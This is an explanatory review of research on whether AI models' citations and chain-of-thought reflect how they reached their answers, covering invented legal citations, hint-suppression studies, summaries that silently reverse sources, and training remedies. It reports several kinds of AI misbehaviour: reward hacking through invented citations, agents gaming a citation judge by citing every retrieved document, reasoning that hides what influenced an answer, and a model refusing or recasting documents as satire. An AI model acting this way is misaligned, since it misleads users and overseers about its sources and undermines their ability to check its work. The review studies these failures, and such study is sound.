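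*CiteAudit* (2026) is a benchmark for software that checks references. It contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated citations, according to *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for research groups. The 31% share of fabricated citations results from how the developers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how often models invent references.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A real source may not address the claim, or may contradict it, and checking that the source exists won't reveal either problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that in SourceCheckup, the audit of medical answers, valid links didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported the answers, even for models with retrieval. For unaided models, none of the studies described here gives separate rates for sources that don't address the claim and sources that contradict it.

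When a model cites sources from memory, they probably fail to address its claims much more often than they contradict them, as in the clinical answers that Zhang and colleagues checked. A remembered title may indicate a paper's topic but not its details, so the model can easily cite a relevant paper for a detail it doesn't contain. But the very low contradiction rate in those clinical answers is a poor guide to the rate for citations from memory, because a model that has looked nothing up has no text to quote from.

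Asking the model whether its source exists may not help. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models generally did well when asked whether real court cases existed, but a model that always answers yes would also do well. Error rates on made-up cases, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", ranged from 0% to 97%. Newer models may do better.

### From criticism to support

Liu and colleagues also examined how the models used the papers they cited. A judge model labelled each citation sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. The "contrasting" label covered contradictory findings, but also competing methods and earlier results that the new paper improved on.

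When the human author's sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, and supporting in 13% to 31%. When the human author's sentence was supporting, the replacement was contrasting in only 4% to 8% of cases.

These figures don't show that the models reversed the meaning of a source, because the models never saw the removed sentence or the paper it cited. They chose which papers to cite based on the citing paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side.

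In one example, the human authors wrote that language models fail to use theory of mind, an understanding of what others think, when making decisions. GPT-5.1 replaced this criticism with the claim that language models can show emergent theory-of-mind abilities, and cited a different paper, "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models". The title fits the new claim, so the citation may be correct.

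The study also has no human control for this task, and a researcher who saw only the neighbouring sentences might often guess the wrong relation too. The overall share of each relation is better evidence that models cite less critically. Contrasting sentences made up 19% of the human originals and 11% to 17% of the replacements. Human annotators saw the same shift in a sample of 77 sentences that GPT-5.1 had replaced. By majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26% to 18%, and the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%.

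In a separate sample in which a third of the human sentences were contrasting, GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting replacements 10.9% of the time without web search and 10.2% with it. Lack of access to the literature therefore doesn't explain why it wrote so few.

A model that prefers supporting citations could contradict its sources by citing a critical paper as support for the view the paper criticizes. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the models' sentences with the contents of the cited papers, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens. We couldn't rely on the models' own labels to find out either, because GPT-5.1 described 67% of its citations as supporting, while the judge gave that label to 41%.

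### Court filings

Courts have dealt with both invented sources and real ones that don't support the claims they are cited for. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated errors. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

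Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records invented authorities separately from false quotations and misrepresented authorities. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, became famous because lawyers had cited decisions that ChatGPT made up. The database lists ten invented authorities in that case, along with one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

The total of 2,334 doesn't show how common each kind of error is, because it counts cases and a single case can contain both. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analysed 719 cases from the database. Invented citations were the most common type and misrepresented precedents were also frequent, but the article gives no count for either. The balance may be shifting toward misrepresentation. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion in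 which a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may disappear as he adds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions seem to come from earlier quarters.

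The database is also weak evidence about unaided models. In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and only 117 of them named the AI tool. Roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers, and some of those products retrieve documents. Nobody knows how many other filings contained errors that courts missed.

Searching a legal database will usually expose an invented case, but even this check has failed. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion as an example. The two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported its full text and kept it for a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

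If a cited case is real, someone has to read it to find an error in how it is described. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected brief without the quotation marks, but it still contained the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

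## Does a contradicting citation reveal a gap between the answer and its justification?

If a cited page contradicts the answer, it doesn't justify the answer, but the contradiction doesn't show how the model reached that answer. A model that relied on memory and one that misread the page can produce the same mismatch. Looking for contradictions also misses most claims that come from memory, since a remembered fact usually agrees with the page. In the invented example below, 180 of 200 claims from memory have citations that pass a check.

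A contradicting citation can also reveal different things depending on what the citation is for. People can see it as a false account of how the model answered, an ordinary mistake, a pointer to the wrong page, or dishonesty.

### A false account of how the model answered

Wallat and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of "attribute", which is to explain something by indicating a cause. They treat a citation that a model writes with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, comparable to chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. On this view, a citation should identify the document that produced the claim, and a model that answers from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

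Some instructions make a citation a claim about where the model got its information. The prompt in *How Do LLMs Cite?* included the instruction "Never cite information you didn't get from the document". Under that rule, if a model answers from memory that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930 and cites a page that gives 1932, the citation misreports where the date came from. Such an error is plausible because, in the paper's experiments, a name shared by the question and the document was a major trigger for the citation.

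But a contradicting citation can also correctly show where the answer came from. If the model took 1930 from the sentence about the arch, the page did produce the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can be faithful even if the model generates it after reaching its conclusion. In the same way, a model can write a date first and then correctly cite the page it took the date from. But if a separate search adds the citations to a finished answer, they aren't the model's account of how it reached that answer.

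### An ordinary mistake

Many contradictions probably have ordinary causes, such as a model missing the word "not", confusing two dates, attaching the wrong passage number, or working from another model's ambiguous notes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes between written reasoning that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already settled on and reasoning that breaks down, so that its steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. A wrong passage number is more like a breakdown than an after-the-fact justification.

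However, the substitution test suggests that not all contradictions are slips. Qwen2.5 7B gave answers that contradicted the edited passages far more often when it could produce the original value unaided, and slips shouldn't depend on what the model had already learned.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the main claim, which fitted the models' beliefs in one version and conflicted with them in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the model only had to summarize the document.

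Every model reported claims accurately less often when they conflicted with its beliefs, by 4 to 32 percentage points when it summarized without reasoning first. The gap nearly vanished for political, historical and similar topics on which the models had no firm belief. The summaries had no citations, and some of the effect seems to come from training that discourages models from repeating harmful claims. Still, the result is hard to explain as carelessness alone, because careless reading should harm both kinds of summary about equally.

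Both kinds of error can therefore occur in the same model, and a single contradiction won't show which one happened. A better test would be to collect many contradictions and check how often the wrong value matches the one the model gives without documents.

### A pointer to the wrong page

People often learn a fact in one place and cite a better source for it. A historian may remember a date from school and cite an archive, and nobody objects if the archive has the date. If a citation only tells readers where to check a claim, the cited page just has to support that claim. A contradiction then means that the citation or the claim needs correcting. It doesn't show that the model misreported how it reached its answer, because the citation never described that. This view suits systems that add citations after writing the answer. In one comparison, their citations supported the claims more often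 than those of systems that cited inline.

Abbas and colleagues reject this view. They argue that a citation implies both that the page supports the statement and that the model took the statement from that page. They write that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim that did not come from it.

A cited source can support an answer even if the model didn't get the answer from it. If a reliable page gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the page is good evidence for that date. If the model learned the date from an independent source, the agreement may even justify more confidence.

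Their objection is stronger when a model can choose among pages that disagree. Suppose that three of ten retrieved pages give 1932 and seven give another year. A model that already has 1932 in memory could cite only the three that agree. Each citation would support the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn about the other seven pages. How the model chose its sources therefore matters even to someone who only wants to check the answer.

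This gap also matters when facts change. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or use other evidence. After a hospital updates its dosing page, a system that answers from memory may keep giving last year's dose and citing that page.

### Dishonesty

A person who cites a page as support while knowing that it disagrees is being dishonest, not just careless like someone who never read it. To call a model dishonest in the same sense, we'd need evidence that it detected the conflict before it cited the page.

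Models can detect such conflicts. Probes have found signs of them inside models before the answer appears, and in Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 14B sometimes flagged the edited dates. It did so more often when the false date was further from the true one. These answers repeated the page's date with a warning that it might be wrong, so they disclosed the conflict. When an answer has no such warning, the model may be hiding the conflict or may not have detected it.

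Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the final answer, can also be tested for a gap between answer and justification. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a suggested answer. In cases where a hint changed the model's choice, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress acknowledgement of it in their answers.

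The gap shows that a final answer can omit something the model has just written in its reasoning. Showing that the model suppressed it would take more evidence, because final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning and keywords are a crude measure of acknowledgement. Leaving out a conflict with a cited page would be more misleading than leaving out a hint, because the citation implies that the page supports the answer.

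Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to reason before summarizing, and classified the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often argued that the source was misinformation, then recast it as fiction, satire or a hypothetical. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss structure or style without considering whether the claim was true, and to change the claim without saying so. In the worst cases of this failure, the summary stated the opposite of the source's claim.

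Neither pattern is clear evidence of dishonesty. For that, we'd need to see a model detect the conflict in its reasoning and then write a summary that could mislead readers, all in the same answer. Claude detected the conflict, but its summary included a sign that something was unusual about the source. GPT-4o's summary could mislead readers, but there was no sign in its reasoning that it had detected the conflict.

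Training can make altered summaries harder to notice. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, faithfully summarized 90.9% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics after its first stage of training on examples, but only 36.3% after a stage that trained it on which answers people prefer. The share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged hardly changed. This is worrying, but a model could learn to reverse claims without intending to deceive.

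A model that recognizes an error when asked about it later may not have recognized it while writing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths problem in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example with an exponent of 2, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out solutions for every exponent of 2 or more. When asked about this step in a separate chat, the same model judged it obviously invalid.

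None of the studies described here includes a trace in which a model writes that a page disagrees with its answer and then cites the page as support without telling the reader, so the evidence doesn't yet support calling a contradicting citation a lie. Researchers could look for such a trace by running the substitution test on reasoning models and reading the chain of thought whenever a model keeps the original date.

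### What one contradiction proves

Suppose that an assistant makes 1,000 cited claims. It takes 200 of them from memory and then cites a page on the topic, which agrees with its memory 90% of the time. It takes the other 800 from the pages it cites and misreads 2.5% of them. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works:

| | From memory | From reading | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
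| Cited page contradicts the claim | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cited page agrees with the claim | 180 | 780 | 960 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each of the 40 contradicted claims is equally likely to have come from memory or from a misreading. The contradiction is still some evidence that the claim came from memory, because it raises the probability from 20% to 50%. An agreeing citation lowers it only from 20% to about 19% (180/960). A reader could check every citation, find that 96% agree with their claims, and still not know that the assistant took a fifth of its claims from memory.

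The result depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the share of claims from memory, *d* the rate at which memory disagrees with the cited page, and *r* the rate at which the model misreads a page. Then

share of contradictions that come from memory = *md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*r*).

The table changes one quantity at a time:

| Case | Share of contradictions that come from memory |
| --- | --- |
| Original example (*m* = 20%, *d* = 10%, *r* = 2.5%) | 50% |
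| Model misreads less often (*r* = 0.5%) | 83% |
| Fewer claims come from memory (*m* = 8.2%) | 26% |
| Memory agrees with the page more often (*d* = 2%) | 17% |

In the last case, a contradiction lowers the probability that the answer came from memory from 20% to 17%. A contradiction raises that probability only if answers from memory contradict the cited pages more often than the model misreads those pages. For very well-known facts, misreading may be the more frequent of the two.

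The 8.2% figure is Abbas and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5 7B. Their test starts with values that appear in both the answer and the passages, so its result is a reasonable stand-in for the share of such claims that come from memory. But the rate depended on how far they moved the date, and nobody has a comparable figure for current commercial assistants. The example also leaves out other causes of contradictions, such as taking a fact from one page and citing another. Including them would lower the share of contradictions that come from memory.

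A contradiction can still be a useful warning that a claim came from memory. Abbas and colleagues show that such warnings are worthwhile if more than 1/(1 + *c*) of them are right, where missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm. Half of the warnings in the original example are right, so they are worthwhile if a missed claim is worse than a false alarm, but have no net benefit if the two are equally bad. They'd still find only 20 of the 200 claims from memory.

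A reader can sometimes learn more by looking up the fact elsewhere. In one substitution test, the edited passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5 7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages. The date 1037 is correct, and the model would be very unlikely to reach it by misreading 1866. When an answer is true and its cited source is false, memory is a much better explanation than misreading, although in an ordinary search the answer could also come from another retrieved page.

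A wrong answer that appears elsewhere on the cited page, as 1930 does on the page about the bridge, is also a clue, since the model may well have misread the page. This clue is less reliable, because a familiar value can lead a model to the wrong part of a text.

### How citations compare with written reasoning

Researchers asked whether chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer before they asked the same about citations. Wallat and colleagues based their planting test on the chain-of-thought research. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, these features influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

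*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In his own study of 12 models, which used the same kinds of hint, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

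Like planted words in a citation test, planted hints show that a model can misrepresent what influenced it, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking pairs of ordinary questions that should have opposite answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. When the question was reversed, it argued that the comparison was meaningless for places on different continents and again answered no, this time incorrectly. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

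Across 4,834 pairs, the share that showed this kind of inconsistency ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini. In the inconsistent cases, the model often changed the facts. For example, it might give a film a different release date in each of its two answers, so that each date fitted the answer.

A model might also recall different facts because the wording of the question changed, rather than to fit an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that this could explain some cases. But in a median of 18% of the inconsistent pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument. The researchers also found early signs of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

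Adding citations to a finished text is more like explaining an answer that is already fixed. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gave models questions with the correct answers and asked them to explain those answers. Their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even for questions they could answer on their own. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on one dataset but less consistently on the other, so a model can have the right answer and the right evidence and still connect them incorrectly.

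An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) planted no hints but still found cases where the chain of thought omitted important parts of the model's decision. In some of these cases, the reasoning included no false cause, but a reader couldn't have predicted the model's action from it. Citations can be incomplete in a similar way, since an agent may use ten pages and cite only two.

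*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers it analyzed, about 21.7% relied on the reasoning to explain the model, in ways that would fail if the reasoning wasn't faithful. It recommends further checks but supports the continued use of chain of thought for communication and for monitoring models. The same approach seems sensible for citations, which are useful even if they don't reliably show what caused an answer.

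The comparison has limits, because citations and reasoning differ in what people can check and in when the model writes them:

| | Citation written with the answer | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can a reader check? | whether the page supports the claim | the facts and logic in the reasoning |
| Could it have caused the claim? | no, if it follows the claim | yes, because it comes before the final answer |
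| How can researchers test its role? | change or remove the cited source | cut short or change the reasoning |

A reader can compare a cited claim with a page that the model didn't write, but there is no such text for the model's account of its own reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a release date, the reader can check the date but not whether it influenced the answer.

The order of claim and citation also matters for experiments. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably settled on the answer already. Removing a citation marker that follows a claim can't change the words before it, so researchers have to change the source instead. The source has the advantage of being a definite part of the model's input that they can edit.

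Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is often better for rejecting an unreliable answer than for certifying that an answer is correct. Citations are useful for both, because a contradicting page is a reason to doubt a claim and a reliable page that agrees is a reason to believe it. But neither kind of page is a reliable guide to how the model reached the claim.

### What developers ask of their models

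Developers' published norms indicate which failures the developers consider dishonest, but they don't show what a model did. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI tested models against the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company lists honesty and transparency among the areas that improved. These overall rates don't show how often the models cited pages that they hadn't used or that contradicted their answers.

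Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true. The norms don't cover performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay a user requests, because Claude and the user both know the essay needn't express Claude's views. A factual answer with a citation would normally be sincere. If Claude recognized that a page contradicted its answer and still presented the page as support, it would seem to violate these norms. An honest misreading of the page would be a different kind of mistake. The distinction between sincere and performative assertions doesn't settle whether citing a page also asserts that the answer came from it.

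The document is clearer about open disagreement. Under its guidance, Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and being deliberately vague to avoid controversy violates honesty. Claude may also carry out a request while saying that it disagrees. If Claude remembers that a film came out in 1977 and the retrieved page gives 1952, these norms favour mentioning both dates and the conflict.

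The constitution also lets Claude report a claim it considers false. For example, if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it isn't endorsing the practice. By the same reasoning, Claude could accurately summarize a study it doubts and add a separate note of disagreement, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful.

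In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead refused to summarize some documents and, when asked to reason first, often recast them as fiction or satire. The constitution may support some of the refusals because it calls for care with potentially harmful subjects such as alternative medicine, though mainly to avoid harm. Describing an apparently serious study as satire is harder to reconcile with the constitution's honesty norms, because it gives the reader a false impression of the source.

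## What brings answers and sources into agreement?

Developers can make cited sources support a model's claims more often. They can have the model choose its evidence before writing or quote it exactly, have another model check each claim afterwards, or reward supported citations during training. None of these methods shows whether the model used its sources. Methods that trace a source's influence on the output address this question, but researchers have scored several of them only on whether the cited sources support the claims. Unsupported citations persist partly because few people notice them. In March 2025, only about 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the Overview.

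### How often do people open the links?

The 1% figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. People also clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The 1% may be somewhat low because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the Overviews in April, after people had made the searches.

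People report clicking far more often than that. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links. Among people who use chatbots for news, the figure is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, which cites the institute's 2026 survey. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives 4% because it counts everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news. It warns that people may misremember their behaviour or give the answer that sounds better.

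Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine assistants. They asked the students to judge each answer's accuracy, which should have encouraged checking. Yet even for ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the click rate for references was only about 12% and the hover rate about 22%.

### Do unsupported citations still win trust?

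In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The researchers found relevant links by searching Google for the finished answer, so even these links didn't show where the answer came from. Some participants instead saw random links from other people's questions.

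Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, but that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they did this with random links, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

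People had less trust in the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. A source's web address is also a weak test of whether it supports the answer. The address can reveal a link to an unrelated site, but a page that contradicts the answer is usually on topic, so its address looks relevant.

In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues' (2025) *Search Arena*, visitors to a public website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The study collected about 12,000 votes. For about 800 conversations, a model also labelled each cited page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting its claim. The researchers then estimated how well each kind of citation predicted the votes, using a standard formula:

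chance that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

where *s* adds up the differences between answers A and B, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient for supporting citations was 0.29, so one extra unit on the study's normalized scale raises an even chance to 57%. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was 0.27, which also gives 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because voters noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

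Experts seem less impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers by researchers who could open the sources. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, and 1.8 points more likely to win if its sources were one standard deviation more varied. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Miroyan and colleagues didn't separate the number of citations from their variety.

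How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

### How can training reward the look of support?

Developers often use votes like these to train a reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If voters rarely open the sources, an answer with an irrelevant citation can score as high as one with a supporting citation. Replacing the voters with models doesn't solve this. Hou and colleagues tested four model judges, which couldn't open the sources and favoured varied citations more strongly than people did. An increase of one standard deviation in citation variety raised an answer's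 chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with people.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this effect in open models without search. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. Across 900 questions, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three models without post-training. Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, because they cited more.

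Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better, so they may invent references simply because someone asked for references. To show that the reward is the cause, researchers would have to change it during training and see whether the rate of invented references changes. The study covers invented sources, but a reward for appearing well supported could equally favour real, on-topic pages that don't back the claim.

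### Which problem does each remedy solve?

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes a response failure, where no combination of the documents supports the answer, from a citation failure, where the answer is right but its citations are incomplete. Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", the answer needs rewriting, but if it gives the right date and cites only the report of the coup, it just needs to add a citation to the document that names the capital.

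Stronger models already have fewer citation failures. When a correct answer depended on one document, both GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B cited it almost every time. When it depended on several, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of them and Llama 54%. The remaining failures call for different remedies:

| Method | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose evidence, then write | claims with no basis in the documents | whether the model chose evidence to fit its memory | several model calls per answer |
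| Exact quotations or pointers | invented or altered quotations | whether the quotation supports the claim | quotations that leave out needed context |
| Check, then repair or withhold | mismatches that the judge detects | whether the model used the source | extra model calls and false alarms |
| Reward supported citations | poor citing habits | whether the model used the source | training, with a judge to score the citations |
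| Trace influence | citations to sources that played no part | whether the source supports the claim | access to the model's internals, or many extra runs |

### Choosing or quoting the evidence

When a model chooses its evidence before writing, it has specific text to work from. In Slobodkin and colleagues' tests, this approach raised the share of supported sentences from about 50% to 79% in long answers but lowered it in summaries. Buchmann and Gurevych note that such designs are complex and slow because they call the model several times for each answer.

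Choosing evidence first doesn't rule out post-rationalization, because the model may have settled on an answer before it chose the evidence. For example, a model that has memorized 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened can select a sentence that agrees with that date and then write its answer from that sentence.

Exact quotations make a citation easier to check. DeepMind built GopherCite in 2022 and trained it to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, or it can extract the passage directly, as Anthropic's citation feature does, so that the model cannot alter it. The clinical study that found only 2 contradictions also required exact quotations.

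An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim. An assistant that gives 1930 as the opening date could quote "Workers joined the halves of the arch in August 1930" in support. The software would find the sentence on the page and accept it. A reader would see the problem at once if the assistant displayed the quotation beside the claim.

### Checking each claim afterwards

A system can also check an answer before the user sees it. A judge compares each claim with its cited source, and the system repairs or withholds the claims that fail. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) treats the check as a prediction of whether an answer is faithful to its passages, so that an application can use a fallback if it isn't. The paper found that better predictions also improve the application's final results.

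The right repair depends on whether the answer or the source is wrong. The table uses the bridge, where the page is right, and the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, where the model gave the true year and the researchers had altered the passages:

| Repair | Answer 1930, page 1932 (page is right) | Answer 1977, page 1952 (answer is right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| find another source for the answer | may attach a page that shares the error | attaches a page with the true year |
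| rewrite the claim to match the page | corrects the answer | replaces a true answer with a false one |
| withhold the claim | removes an error | removes a true answer |
| give both years | the reader sees the conflict | the reader sees the conflict |

The last option, reporting the disagreement, is the only safe one when the system can't determine which side is wrong. It makes answers longer, though, and reporting every small disagreement would make them tiresome to read.

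False alarms are another problem. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, 40 of which contradict their sources. At GPT-5.4's error rates in Verma's test on court opinions, it would flag about 24 of the 40, along with about 126 good claims. The system would then mostly be repairing claims that didn't need it, and might damage some of them.

Finding a new source can also hide post-rationalization. In the previous section's invented example, 200 of 1,000 claims came from memory, and 40 claims contradicted their cited pages. If the system finds a supporting page for each of the 40, every citation passes, but 200 claims still come from memory, and the contradictions that were a sign of this are gone. *Reading Citations from Attention* makes the related point that tools like CiteFix are easy to add to an existing system but separate the citation from the process that produced the answer.

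Rewriting the claim is different because the new wording comes from the source. If a system rereads the source and changes 1930 to 1932, the source has helped determine the final claim, even though it played no part in the first draft.

### Rewarding citations and reasoning

In Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, search agents trained mainly on whether the final answer is correct cited no more faithfully than the model they started from. Newer methods also reward the citations.

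In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge splits a report into claims and scores each one. A claim gets a recall of 1 if its sources fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. It also gets a precision score for whether the sources contain key information relevant to the claim. The reward combines the two scores as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a precision of 1, a fully supported claim earns a reward of 1, and a partly supported one earns 0.67. Recall is 0 whether the source contradicts the claim or is irrelevant to it, so the claim earns 0 in both cases. The reward therefore discourages contradicting and irrelevant citations equally.

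A model can learn to raise such a score without improving its citations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it retrieved so that at least one is bound to support the claim. The agent's developers had the judge penalize irrelevant citations. A less obvious trick might be to write vague sentences that need no citation, since *DEEPRUBRIC* gives uncited claims a precision of 1 and has the judge decide only whether they needed a source.

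In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), agents answer questions that require several linked facts. They earn credit for a fact only if the cited pages fully support it and it connects to the final answer through other supported facts. This prevents another shortcut, which is earning credit for well-cited facts that are irrelevant to the answer. The paper reports that the method discouraged shortcuts and led to more complete, better-supported solutions.

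None of these rewards depends on where the claim came from. A model that answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees gets the same reward as one that read the page first. Rewarding support could therefore make a model better at post-rationalizing, although these papers don't test for that.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, come closer to the question of use by rewarding the reasoning between a search and the answer. Their method, VERITAS, encourages an agent to search for what its reasoning identifies as missing, to reason from what the search returns, and to give an answer that follows from that reasoning. They first measured how well existing agents did this. On Natural Questions, accuracy was a poor guide to whether the reasoning fitted the retrieved text:

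| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning that fits the retrieved text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 7B | 48.0% | 68.5% |
| Search-R1 7B, "Format" version | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| DeSA 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| ReSearch 7B | 39.6% | 70.7% |

The most accurate agent in this table had the lowest score for using its search results. Compared with a similar Search-R1 model, a model trained with VERITAS scored about 14% higher on how well its reasoning matched its search results, and about 7.7% higher on how well its answer matched its reasoning. Accuracy also rose.

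Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured, because Zhou and colleagues used the same criteria to reward the agents and to evaluate them. An agent can also write reasoning that agrees with a source page while taking its answer from memory. A substitution test on agents trained this way would show whether they follow their sources more often or only write as if they do.

### Citations computed from influence

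Developers can calculate a citation from what influenced the output instead of asking the model for one. ContextCite does this by removing passages and measuring how the output changes, which works without access to the model's internals but requires many extra runs.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE, which works in three steps:

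1. For each word or word fragment in the answer, it compares the model's prediction with and without the retrieved documents. A large difference means that the documents affected that part of the answer.
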